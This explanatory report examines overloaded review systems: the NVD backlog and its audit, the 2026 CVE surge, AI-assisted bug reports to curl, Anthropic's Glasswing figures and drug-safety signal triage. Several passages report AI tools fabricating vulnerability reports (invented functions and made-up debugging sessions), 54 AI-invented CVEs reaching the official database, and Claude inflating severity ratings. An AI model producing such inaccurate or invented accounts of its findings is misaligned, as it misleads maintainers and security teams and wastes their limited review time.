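Neither figure gives the share of reports that anyone reads. Sources told BuzzFeed News, during its investigation of leaked reports, that most go unread. Firmer numbers exist for a different report, which banks must file for any cash transaction above $10,000, whether or not it looks suspicious. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of these in the government's main database between 2014 and 2023. This shows how little attention a typical mandatory report receives, though a database can still be useful when people open few of its records.

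### From laboratory searches to expert review

Researchers disagree about how far the rare-target results apply to experts. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explain missed tumours, because radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image and read fewer than 100 a day. The volunteers in their study answered in under three seconds on average. They also cited a 2003 study in which rarity had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

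In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) later tested the question in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half of the cases showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the normal workload were found by all six.

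The two settings differed in rarity, but the radiologists also knew that the second session was an experiment. Evans and colleagues argue that people should be more motivated when they believe a real patient depends on them, which would make the gap smaller. That is plausible, although people may also try harder when they know someone is testing them. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between professionals and novices across the studies they combined, so there is little reason to think expertise gives much protection.

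There is better reason to think that laboratory experiments exaggerate the effect. Many of them tell people after every answer whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards caution in those experiments. Being told repeatedly that nothing was there may teach people not to expect a target. Reviewers at most institutions get no such feedback. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, they began to count milder cases as problems once clear ones became rare. Reviewers who get no feedback might likewise exaggerate minor flaws instead of missing serious ones.

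All of these search experiments used images, which people can judge in seconds or minutes. First-pass sorting of a long queue is fairly similar, because a reviewer glances at each report and decides whether to keep it. Reviewing a patent application or a complicated software flaw takes hours and requires building an argument, so the examiners' record is a better guide to that kind of work. It shows what happened when the time per application halved, but not what would happen if most applications were also machine-written and worthless.

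## Why did the US vulnerability database fall behind?

The National Vulnerability Database is a useful test of whether AI caused an overload, because there are monthly counts of new records and an outside estimate of how many its staff could process. The backlog began in February 2024, when a contract lapsed and work almost stopped. It grew through 2025 mainly because NIST had too few trained analysts and gave them other duties. AI became the larger problem in 2026, when new records exceeded what even a full team could have handled.

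### From a reported flaw to an enriched record

A CVE record starts when someone reports a flaw to a CVE Numbering Authority, which is typically the maker of the affected product or a security research organisation. The authority adds a record to the CVE list, which the MITRE Corporation maintains for the US cybersecurity agency CISA. The NVD copies each new record within about an hour. NIST's analysts, who are contractors, then enrich it with four kinds of detail:

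| Detail | What it tells users | Did CISA supply it too? |
|---|---|---|
| Severity score | How serious the flaw is, from 0 to 10 | Yes |
| Weakness type | What kind of mistake caused the flaw | Yes |
| Affected products | Which products and versions have the flaw | From May to December 2024 |
| References | Where to find advisories and other sources | Yes |

The fullest account of what went wrong is a May 2026 audit by the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database*. The auditors estimated that assigning severity scores and compiling product lists took up 80% of enrichment time, with product lists taking the most.

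Product lists matter because other software reads them. A scanning tool can compare the names and versions in the NVD with the programs on a company's computers and flag the machines that need a patch. The names have to match a standard dictionary that only NIST maintains, and an analyst has to add any missing product by hand. Vendors can suggest entries only by email, and even large ones have struggled with the format, so analysts have to redo their lists.

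### The lapse of February 2024

Until 2024 the analysts generally kept up. NIST relied almost entirely on one contractor, under an arrangement open only to small businesses. A larger company bought that contractor in January 2021, which made the contractor ineligible for renewal, and NIST's managers knew this by July 2022. They had about 19 months to find a replacement before February 2024 but didn't have a new contract in place until May. The new team didn't finish training until November.

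NIST was also short of money. CISA gave nearly $3.8 million to the NVD in the 2023 fiscal year, about half of the NVD's funding, and nothing in 2024. According to the inspector general, the head of the division that runs the NVD was unwilling to ask for more money, and NIST's leaders did not transfer funds for the new contract until more than a month after enrichment had effectively stopped.

NIST disputes this in its reply to the auditors, which says that the division did ask for money and that NIST's laboratory budget fell by about $20 million that year. NIST found $2.285 million for the NVD in 2024 and $2 million in 2025, which replaced about 60% of CISA's contribution in the first year and just over half in the second. The lost funding probably made the lapse worse, but it doesn't explain the whole delay, because NIST had known about the contract problem for more than a year before CISA's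 money ended.

The stoppage accounts for almost all of the original backlog. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a dataset built from the public CVE list, shows about 14,700 new CVEs from February to May 2024, and the backlog was about 13,000 at the start of June. In an April 2024 notice on its *National Vulnerability Database* page, NIST blamed "a change in interagency support" and growth in software, and therefore in flaws, but did not mention AI.

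### Why the backlog doubled

In May 2024 NIST said it expected to clear the backlog by the end of September. The inspector general calculated that this would have required processing about 6,200 records a month. Clearing the backlog of 13,000 in four months would take 3,250 a month, and NIST also had to process the roughly 2,900 new records that arrived each month that summer. NIST never processed more than 5,000 records in a month through the end of 2025.

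The auditors estimated that NIST could have processed about 5,300 vulnerabilities a month if every analyst had been fully trained and had worked only on enrichment. That was too few to meet the deadline, but it was 2,400 more than the 2,900 arriving each month. At that rate, NIST would have cleared the backlog in about five and a half months, by mid-November 2024.

NIST never had that full team at work, because training took a long time and managers also assigned analysts to other tasks, such as answering emails and supporting a separate programme of security checklists. In 2025 the analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records, 45% more than in any earlier year, but about 47,800 new ones arrived. A team processing 5,300 a month would have enriched 63,600 that year. The backlog passed 27,000 by the end of the year.

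The estimate of 5,300 a month may be optimistic, since no month has matched it. But new CVEs averaged about 4,000 a month in 2025, so volume alone could explain why the backlog grew that year only if the estimate were at least a third too high.

NIST conceded in November 2024 that its deadline had been "optimistic". It blamed the format of the data from outside contributors, which its systems could not import efficiently. One of those contributors was CISA, which had started its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024. Until March 2025, NIST was unwilling to use CISA's work to complete records because NIST's system would have made it look like the work of an NVD analyst.

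The two agencies also repeated each other's work, even though they used the same contractor. The inspector general found at least 21,000 cases in which both had done the same task for the same CVE, and put the cost to NIST at about $200,000. That is small compared with the NVD's 2023 funding of roughly $7.6 million, so duplication can't explain much of the backlog. NIST might have gained more by using CISA's product lists, which CISA stopped making in December 2024, partly because they took so long to make.

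### Late work on flaws already under attack

Delay matters most for flaws that attackers are already using. CISA lists these in its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, and federal agencies had two weeks to fix each one during the audit period. NIST told its analysts to put these flaws first but gave them no deadline. The auditors considered one weekday a reasonable time for NIST to notice and enrich a new entry. Of 226 entries between February 2024 and December 2025, about 77 (34%) took longer.

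This measure treats a record finished on the second day the same as one finished months later, so it is a poor guide to how much danger the delays caused. NIST did eventually process these flaws, and by its own account none remained in the backlog by April 2026. But an agency that sorts its queue by urgency needs to check whether it is processing urgent items faster, and NIST had set no standard for checking this.

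### The disputed severity scores

NIST could save time by no longer scoring flaws that already had a score. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations in the CVE programme included scores in their submissions, and CISA scored flaws submitted without one. The inspector general estimated that NIST could put about $800,000 to better use over two years by cutting back on its own scoring.

To see how consistent severity scores are, the auditors took a random sample of 72 vulnerabilities and had two of three in-house cybersecurity specialists score each one. The specialists completed 69, and the two scorers gave identical answers on only 8 of these, or 12%. No NIST analyst took part, although some press reports described the result as NIST disagreeing with outsiders.

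The 12% comes from a strict test. In the version of the system that the specialists used, a score depends on eight questions, such as whether an attacker can strike over a network and whether the attacker first needs an account. The specialists matched only if they gave the same answer to all eight. If two people agree on each question 77% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all eight only about 12% of the time (0.77^8 ≈ 0.12). Different sets of answers can also produce the same score, so the specialists may have agreed on severity much more often than on the full set of answers.

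NIST replied that its analysts train for several months and double-check every score, and that the result shows why one body should score everything the same way. The test didn't include NIST's scores, so it can't settle whether NIST is right. But even consistent scores are less useful if they arrive months after security teams have had to decide what to patch.

### NIST's other objections

NIST accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations, including one to develop a strategic plan, which the NVD had never had. But its lawyers called the audit unfair and incomplete. They argued that the auditors had overlooked NIST's legal duties, including its duty under one law to assign severity metrics to flaws in open-source software. The inspector general answered that the law doesn't require NIST to calculate a score for every flaw. NIST conceded in its technical comments that its duty "may not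 require independent, duplicative calculation".

The lawyers also wanted the auditors to mention that the contract lapse coincided with the widespread use of AI and a rapid rise in reported vulnerabilities. They cited a 263% increase in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025. That increase is real, but much of it has explanations other than AI. SecurityWeek's *CISA* (2025) reported that the number of numbering authorities passed 400 in 2024 and 460 in 2025. Zero Day Clock, a public vulnerability tracker, attributes part of the growth in records to more organisations being able to file them.

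Linux became a CVE numbering authority in February 2024 and began assigning CVEs to thousands of bug fixes, according to Epoch AI. New CVEs across all organisations rose by about 40% that year, from 28,300 to 39,700. AI tools may have found some of those flaws, but neither of Linux's filing changes depended on AI.

### The April 2026 priority rules

On 15 April 2026, NIST (2026) stopped trying to enrich every CVE. It now gives priority to three groups, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes:

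- flaws in CISA's KEV catalog
- flaws in software that the federal government uses
- flaws in critical software, which a 2021 executive order defines

Other new CVEs still appear in the database, but NIST labels them as lowest priority and does not schedule them for immediate enrichment. It also took tens of thousands of backlogged records from before 1 March 2026 out of the queue without enriching them. It moved them into a "Not Scheduled" category and will consider them as resources allow. These records now form an unread tier, meaning findings set aside during triage with no date for review.

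NIST also stopped routinely scoring flaws that are submitted with a score. It re-examines altered records only if it knows of a change that affects the enrichment. Users can email NIST to ask it to score or enrich a particular CVE, and it will schedule the work as resources allow. NIST acknowledges that its criteria may miss some flaws with a high potential impact. Requests can get some of these enriched, but users have to suspect that a flaw matters before they have the details that would help show that it does.

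The inspector general had sent NIST a draft of the audit on 2 April and noted in the final version that these changes followed its recommendations. Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reported that NIST then had until 25 July to submit an action plan.

### How much of the 2026 surge came from AI?

The new rules took effect just before monthly volume tripled. The table compares Epoch AI's counts with the 5,300 records a month that the auditors thought a full team could process:

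| Month in 2026 | New CVEs | Multiple of full-team capacity |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 0.8 |
| March | 5,923 | 1.1 |
| May | 6,824 | 1.3 |
| July | 9,756 | 1.8 |
| September | 14,922 | 2.8 |
| November | 17,223 | 3.2 |

The total from January to November was about 106,000 CVEs, though counts differ slightly between sources. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) lists 100,222 from VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 from another tracker the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

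Forecasters underestimated the rise. In the spring an engineer at Cisco expected 70,135 CVEs for the year, and in May the inspector general projected more than 60,000. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), a July post from the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, described a revised forecast of about 66,000. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported that the projection had reached 96,000 by September, and the actual total passed that within two months. A review body that had hired enough people to handle any of these forecasts would still have been understaffed.

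Estimates of AI's share vary widely because they measure different things. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing", but by 9 November VulnCheck had credited only 442 CVEs to Anthropic, or about 0.5% of the year's total. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck attributed 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery, according to The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026). That is about 3% of the CVEs published in that period. These counts depend on someone disclosing AI's role, and many finders have no reason to, so they are better read as minimums.

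A rough alternative is to compare 2026 with the earlier trend. New CVEs rose by about 20% in 2025. Another 20% rise would have meant about 51,000 from January to November 2026, so about 52% of the actual total was above the trend. With 40% growth, as in 2024, that share would be about 44%. Bressers's "majority" is therefore plausible, especially for the later months.

Some of this excess may have other causes. In an analysis of serious flaws, Epoch AI (2026) cautions that growing interest in finding bugs may explain part of the rise. AI may also have found some flaws that people would have found anyway, so its share of discoveries may be larger than its effect on the total. Publication totals also don't separate real flaws from fabricated ones.

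There is better evidence that the surge is more than a change in who files records. Epoch AI looked only at 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, and found that they published about 2,500 flaws of high or critical severity in July, roughly five times their monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos. Oracle patched 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and Microsoft credited AI for a record 622 fixes that month.

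AI also seems to have made some records slower to process. According to Infosecurity Magazine, NIST computer scientist Harold Booth told a conference in April that the number of product names was growing, largely because of new discovery tools based on language models. Each product missing from the dictionary needs a new entry, and adding one is already among the slowest parts of enrichment.

### Could a well-run database have kept up?

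The balance between management failure and volume changed over time:

| Period | Average new CVEs a month | Main reason NIST fell behind |
|---|---|---|
| February to May 2024 | 3,700 | The contract lapsed and work nearly stopped |
| June 2024 to December 2025 | 3,700 | Too few trained analysts, with other duties |
| January to April 2026 | 5,100 | An old backlog, with new volume near full-team capacity |
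| May to November 2026 | 12,300 | Volume far above full-team capacity |

December 2025 was the only month in 2024 and 2025 with more than 5,300 new CVEs. If the auditors' estimate is about right, a full team could therefore have kept up for almost all of that time. But because volume had grown, each month of lost work added more records to the backlog than it would have a few years earlier.

Good management would no longer have prevented a backlog in 2026. If NIST had started March with no backlog and a team processing 5,300 records a month, about 50,000 records would still have been waiting by the end of November, nearly twice the backlog at the end of 2025. The same team would have kept up if the number of CVEs had continued to grow by 20% a year, because about 4,800 a month would have arrived.

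Hiring could hardly have closed the gap in time, because matching November's volume would have required a team more than three times as large, and the analysts who started under the May 2024 contract needed about six months to become fully trained. The priority rules help only if the priority groups are small enough for the team to cover. At November's volume, a team processing 5,300 CVEs a month could cover them only if they made up less than 31% of new CVEs.

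NIST's earlier failures did leave it in a weaker position when the surge came. It already had a large backlog, was still drafting its strategic plan, and had lost some of its users' trust. In a survey by the inspector general, 75% of respondents said they relied less on the NVD than before the backlog, although 80% agreed that it offered unique data. The respondents had all signed a 2024 letter complaining about the NVD, so they were probably more critical than the average user.

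### NIST turns to automation

On 12 August 2026, NIST asked the public how it should modernise the database. Its request contained 30 questions, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026), and answers were due by 13 October. TechInformed reported that NIST wanted to know which parts of vulnerability management AI could automate and which should stay under human review. NIST plans to use the answers in its strategic planning but doesn't appear to have published any decisions based on them yet.

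NIST has started to automate enrichment. In NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future*, Booth and a colleague describe V-etalon, an AI tool meant to help enrich records, and a project to revise the product-naming system. In *ITL AI Webinar* (2026), NIST announced a September event that would present early results from an AI agent workflow in use at the NVD.

A team that can process 5,300 CVEs a month by hand could enrich every CVE from November only if such tools cut the analysts' time per record by about 69%. Automating severity scores alone wouldn't save that much, because analysts spend most of their time on product lists. Scoring may also be hard to automate well. When the inspector general's staff extended their scoring test to an AI model, they found about as much inconsistency as among their own specialists.

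Better coordination would help too, but the number of agencies involved is growing. CyberScoop's *NIST wants to overhaul its vulnerability database for the AI age* describes a new federal clearinghouse for information on AI threats, which the Treasury oversees, and a separate system at Carnegie Mellon University for reports of flaws found by AI. It is unclear how the Treasury's clearinghouse will work with the NVD. Unless the agencies divide the work clearly, they could duplicate each other's work, as NIST and CISA did.

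## Are AI vulnerability reports mostly false, or true but too many?

CVE totals don't show how many of the reports behind them were worth making. The people who read the reports can judge that better, and Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, has described that work in unusual detail. Until early 2026, curl received many AI-generated reports of flaws that didn't exist. Since March, most reports have pointed to something real, but there are far more of them, and ordinary bugs outnumber security flaws.

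curl has an estimated thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to cars, so a serious flaw could affect a very large number of people. The team that checks the reports is small. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, counted seven maintainers, who at that time received three or four reports a week.

### Fabricated reports and the end of the bounty

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who reported real vulnerabilities. It had received 477 reports by October 2024, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024). About 15% described real vulnerabilities, and another 19% described ordinary bugs that attackers couldn't exploit. The remaining 65% described neither, so most reports were already wrong before AI tools became common.

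AI then made wrong reports much easier to write. Stenberg's October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) examines one of them. The function it named as the cause did not exist, the crash did not happen, and the debugging session offered as evidence was made up. According to Stenberg's newsletter of 20 December 2025, curl received 12 reports in one week that month and confirmed none. In January, seven more arrived within 16 hours. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability. His newsletter of 16 January 2026 put the total for the year so far at 20.

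*curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Pinggy, puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at under 5%. Pinggy published the post in July, but Stenberg had already put the share at 15% to 16% in April, so the lower figure fits the winter better.

curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, as Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) announced. He hoped that people would stop sending poorly researched reports if they had no chance of a reward. The project also left HackerOne, a commercial platform for such reports, but *curl security moves again* (2026) calls that a mistake. curl returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards. Later that month the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded people for finding flaws in widely used open-source software, paused new submissions, according to Pinggy.

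### Better reports, and more of them

The number of reports to curl fell for a few weeks after the bounty ended, then rose well past its old level. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post in Stenberg's *Tag Archives*. In one October week it received about ten a day, according to his newsletter of 24 October 2026. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, although AI had played some part in every report of the previous few months.

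The improvement probably came more from better AI tools than from the end of the bounty. When Stenberg asked in April, maintainers of more than 20 other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend.

| Reports to curl | Vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 477 under the bounty, to October 2024 | 15% | 19% | 65% |
| 2026, before November | 15% to 16% | About 43% | About 42% |
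| 45 from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, November 2026 | 11% | 80% | 9% |

The middle row's vulnerability share is from April, and the last column of that row is the remainder. If the April share held, about 58% of reports in 2026 identified a real problem, compared with 35% under the bounty, so the AI-assisted reports were more accurate than the mostly human ones before them.

The last row comes from a service that scans open-source projects for security flaws. A curl maintainer signed the project up in late October, and on 5 November an automated email reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, says the team judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs, and one to be completely wrong.

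That batch was mostly true in the sense that about 91% of the findings identified a real problem in the code, but only 11% were what the email said they were. The team would probably have accepted a few more earlier in the year, before it raised its standard for calling something a vulnerability.

Other AI searches of curl had similar results. In May the first scan with Claude Mythos Preview listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The security team spent several hours checking them and found that one was a minor vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were behaviour that curl's documentation already described. In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits spent a week searching the code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and reported 22 issues. The team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability when Stenberg's newsletter came out on 12 June 2026.

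AI tools are good at finding odd behaviour and worse at judging whether an attacker could exploit it. Stenberg notes that human reporters have the same weakness. Many of the new reports rely on combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, or on failures so obvious that any programmer would notice them.

Duplicates are also common because several people run similar tools on the same code. They don't help curl's users, but a maintainer still has to read each one closely enough to recognise it as a duplicate.

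### Why a good report takes longer

As Ellis noted of bug-report queues, obvious junk is quick to close, but plausible reports take up reviewers' time. The curl team has to reproduce the problem, decide whether it is a vulnerability and agree on how serious it is. If it is real, someone also has to fix it, work out which versions contain it and write an advisory for users. In his October talk, Stenberg said this takes hours to days per issue and that higher-quality reports take longer.

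Suppose a team receives 20 reports a week, of which 18 are fakes that take half an hour each to check and two are plausible and take eight hours each. Checking them all takes 25 hours. If 12 of the 20 are plausible instead, it takes 100 hours, although the number of reports hasn't changed. At curl, the number has risen as well. Even at four hours a report, ten reports a day would keep five people busy full time.

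AI has made it easier for reporters to write working code that triggers the problem, and reports now often include it. But the reports also tend to be repetitive and hundreds of lines long. A guide in Stenberg's *Category Archives* asks reporters to begin with a short explanation in their own words, partly to check that they understand the flaw.

Checking findings can cost far more than producing them. Stenberg's talk quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers review them at 30 minutes each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not counting any fixes. Contrast sells security products, so it has a reason to choose a striking case, but the calculation is simple and 30 minutes is short by curl's standards.

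A project that judges a bug harmless may have to defend that decision. In December 2025 curl fixed a minor bug that an attacker could exploit only with an unusual form of web address and, in practice, access to the victim's machine. curl declined to give the bug a CVE number, and the reporter appealed to MITRE, which oversees such disputes. MITRE asked curl to explain its decision in February, May and June before siding with curl on 24 June. This appeals process is one reason curl can't simply ignore minor vulnerabilities. If it refuses to give a real vulnerability a CVE number, another organisation can assign one.

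### Invented flaws in the official database

Fabricated reports still get through where nobody who knows the code checks them. In August 2026 the security firm JFrog examined 55 CVEs from one GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. The fakes included supposedly critical flaws in SQLite, a widely used database program, and one received the maximum severity score of 10. The fakes reached the US government's official vulnerability database.

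Enrichment doesn't test whether a flaw exists, so a fake vulnerability can pass through every later step if the organisation that assigns the CVE number doesn't check with the software's maintainers. curl avoids this by being its own numbering authority, so its maintainers decide which flaws in curl receive a CVE.

The JFrog case is weak evidence of how common fakes are. Even if all 54 had appeared in July 2026, they would have made up only about 0.6% of that month's new CVEs. But a few fakes with high scores can waste a lot of security teams' effort. Constantin warns that AI coding agents are especially likely to be fooled, since people now trust them to fix bugs from such records.

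### What Glasswing's figures count

Project Glasswing provides evidence from many projects besides curl. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that Mythos and its other Claude models have found in open-source software. By 2 November, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be valid.

That percentage and the 11% at curl measure different things. The firms count a finding as valid if they decide that the flaw is real, even if someone else has already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it because it falls outside the threats they guard against. Some of these findings would count as ordinary bugs at curl. The firms' figure also depends on contractors' judgements, and Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

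Claude also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. In Anthropic's May results, reviewers agreed that only 62% of the flaws Claude had rated high or critical were that serious. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a VulnCheck analysis, compared Claude's ratings with those of maintainers. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two categories, while the maintainers put 51.3% there. A maintainer who trusts Claude's ratings will therefore treat far too many reports as urgent.

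Garrity doubts the rate of valid findings too, because Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones (202). The comparison is shaky, since the dashboard showed 421 patches at about the same time, a mismatch Garrity also criticises. Either way, the evidence doesn't suggest that most of the models' findings are false.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

The dashboard shows more clearly how far repair has fallen behind. The May figures come from Openwall (2026), a security mailing list that quoted the dashboard at the time.

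| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The usual 90 days helped explain the low number of patches in May, but they have long since passed for the older reports. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of the 1,596 flaws reported by then, or 61%, had no known patch more than five months later. Anthropic may have missed some patches, and some findings needed none because they were duplicates or too minor to fix, but these seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

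In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier found it suspicious that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details. Anthropic says publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It now posts a coded fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can check the details against it once they are published.

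There are two bottlenecks, one at Anthropic and one at the open-source projects. Anthropic says that human checking limits how fast it can report flaws. By November, about 28,000 of its candidate flaws had neither gone through outside review nor gone straight to maintainers. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 reports, most of those they received, but had released patches for only 629.

Assessing a report may take longer than writing the patch. Stenberg says that his team can usually fix a flaw quickly once they have confirmed it, and that most of the time goes into the assessment. Anthropic had also sent 3,225 of its reports, nearly two-thirds, without independent review. Some maintainers ask for unreviewed reports, but they then have to do all of the checking themselves.

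Companies that fix their own code have coped better. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities it found in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Stenberg's talk lists 127 security fixes in one Chrome update, up from 30, and at least 52 in one from Apple, up from 20. Anthropic reported in May that business customers had used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It said they were this fast largely because they were fixing their own software and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

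Open-source projects have gained few extra staff. curl's security team had seven members in September 2025, and Pinggy still counted seven in July 2026. That month the team stopped accepting vulnerability reports so its members could rest, and a few other projects did the same. Only customers with paid support contracts could still get help. Stenberg writes on his blog (*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*) that this might have led worried companies to buy a contract, but none did.

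AI companies have offered some help. Anthropic has partnered with a foundation project that helps maintainers sort reports, and in *Expanding Project Glasswing* it promised to gradually shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them. It is too early to tell from the patch figures how much difference this will make.

curl has also turned to outsiders. Since 26 October it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, accepts that this doesn't reduce the work each report needs and gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. The team judged that flaws below high severity were minor enough to take that risk.

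AI can write patches too, but someone has to check them. Several of the 45 OSS Scanner findings came with a suggested fix. A few were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to study the report and write the fix. In the completely wrong finding, the scanner had the problem backwards, and its patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it illustrates the danger of merging such patches unread. Nearly two weeks after the email arrived, 11 of the 41 real problems still had no fix.

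### The case for welcoming the reports

All of these flaws were in the code before anyone reported them. If AI tools can find a flaw for a well-meaning researcher, they can probably find it for an attacker, so ignoring the report leaves users exposed. Stenberg agrees and, despite the strain on his team, rejects calls to ignore AI-assisted reports because the flaws they describe are often real.

The best example is a flaw that an Anthropic researcher found with OSS Scanner and reported to curl on 15 September. A malicious server could in principle run its own code on the machine of anyone who used curl to upload a file to it. An attack would have been difficult, but the curl team rated the flaw high in severity, only the third such rating since 2021. The team confirmed the flaw within hours, shortened the release cycle by two weeks and published a fix on 14 October, along with fixes for 21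 lesser vulnerabilities. If the report had arrived on 1 July, during the pause, it would have waited a month.

AI reports also work well when the people submitting them take responsibility for them. Engineers at the security company Aisle used AI to find 35 of curl's published vulnerabilities, more than any other group. They also contributed dozens of code changes and did much of the work that other reporters leave to the maintainers. Stenberg describes the experience as entirely positive.

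The argument is weaker for minor flaws. Stenberg says AI mostly finds problems that no user has ever run into, while users report problems they have had. Each CVE also creates work outside the project, because security teams around the world have to check and update their copies of curl. Reviewing trivial flaws also leaves less time for other work. During the July pause, curl's maintainers went back to reviewing proposed features and improving code that they had neglected for months.

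How long the gain lasts depends on how quickly new flaws replace the old ones. Stenberg expects the wave of reports to slow eventually, but he acknowledges that new features and bug fixes keep adding flaws, and curl's developers merge about 11 changes a day.

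## How do drug-safety agencies sort millions of reports?

Drug-safety agencies use statistics to find the groups of reports that need an expert's attention. They have received more reports than their staff can read closely since long before AI could write case reports. They can add their reports together, unlike the curl team, which has to judge each report separately because any of them may describe a different flaw.

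### From a patient to a warning

A case report begins when a doctor or patient suspects that a medicine has caused harm and tells the manufacturer or a national agency. *“Artificial Intelligence” for Pharmacovigilance* (Ball and Dal Pan, 2022) describes what US manufacturers do next. A company must prepare a report once it can identify a patient, a reporter, a suspected medicine and a reaction. Its staff assess whether the harm is serious and check whether the medicine's official information already lists it. They ask the reporter for missing details, then send the agency a set of coded fields and a written account.

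The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives more than two million of these reports a year (Eglovitch 2024, *Official*). It kept them in a database called FAERS until 11 March 2026, when it moved the data to a new platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to its *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. AEMS is also replacing separate databases for vaccines, medical devices, food, tobacco and animal products. The FDA puts the total across all of them at about six million reports a year, so that figure isn't comparable with the two million.

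The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs Europe's database, EudraVigilance. Its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) counts 1,765,581 new reports about medicines on the market. Manufacturers sent 86% and national agencies sent the rest. The reports covered about 1.13 million patients, fewer than the number of reports because a follow-up report with new information counts separately.

A patient can also appear in several reports that seem unrelated, for example if a doctor writes to the agency and the patient phones the manufacturer. Counting the same person repeatedly could make one case look like a pattern, so agencies try to merge duplicates before they calculate anything. In 2025 the European Medicines Agency assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates and created 106,666 merged reports.

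Software then produces a statistical summary for each active substance, showing which reactions people have reported with it. Staff at EMA and the national agencies look through these summaries every one, three or six months. If a combination of medicine and reaction looks suspicious, they review the evidence in detail. Signals that hold up go to EMA's safety committee, which decides what to do about them. The European Medicines Agency gives these numbers for each stage:

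| Stage in Europe, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Case reports received | 1,765,581 |
| Statistical summaries produced | 14,555 |
| Potential signals that EMA staff reviewed in detail | 1,201 |
| Signals that the safety committee assessed | 60 |
| Signals that led to an update of a medicine's official information | 26 |

A row can include items that are not in the row above. The 1,201 potential signals cover only the medicines that EMA itself monitors, and about a quarter came from scientific papers. EMA staff closed 894 of the potential signals, kept 99 under observation and sent 33 to the committee, while 175 were still open. The committee's other 27 signals came from national agencies. The committee was still assessing 21 of its 60 signals at the end of the year, so the number of updates may rise.

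Some of these signals were urgent. Reports of older people needing hospital treatment after a live chikungunya vaccine led to a formal EU review. Other signals were minor, such as eyelash growth in patients taking the cancer drug afatinib.

In the United States, the FDA publishes potential signals every quarter while it is still evaluating them. It stresses that a listing doesn't mean the medicine caused the harm. The FDA may later decide that no action is needed, change the label or, in the most serious cases, have the medicine withdrawn.

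### Finding a pattern in the counts

Agencies usually can't calculate how often a medicine causes harm, because they don't know how many people took it, as *Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* explains. They can still check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of one medicine's reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)* (2017) recommends this approach when reports arrive too fast for staff to examine each one.

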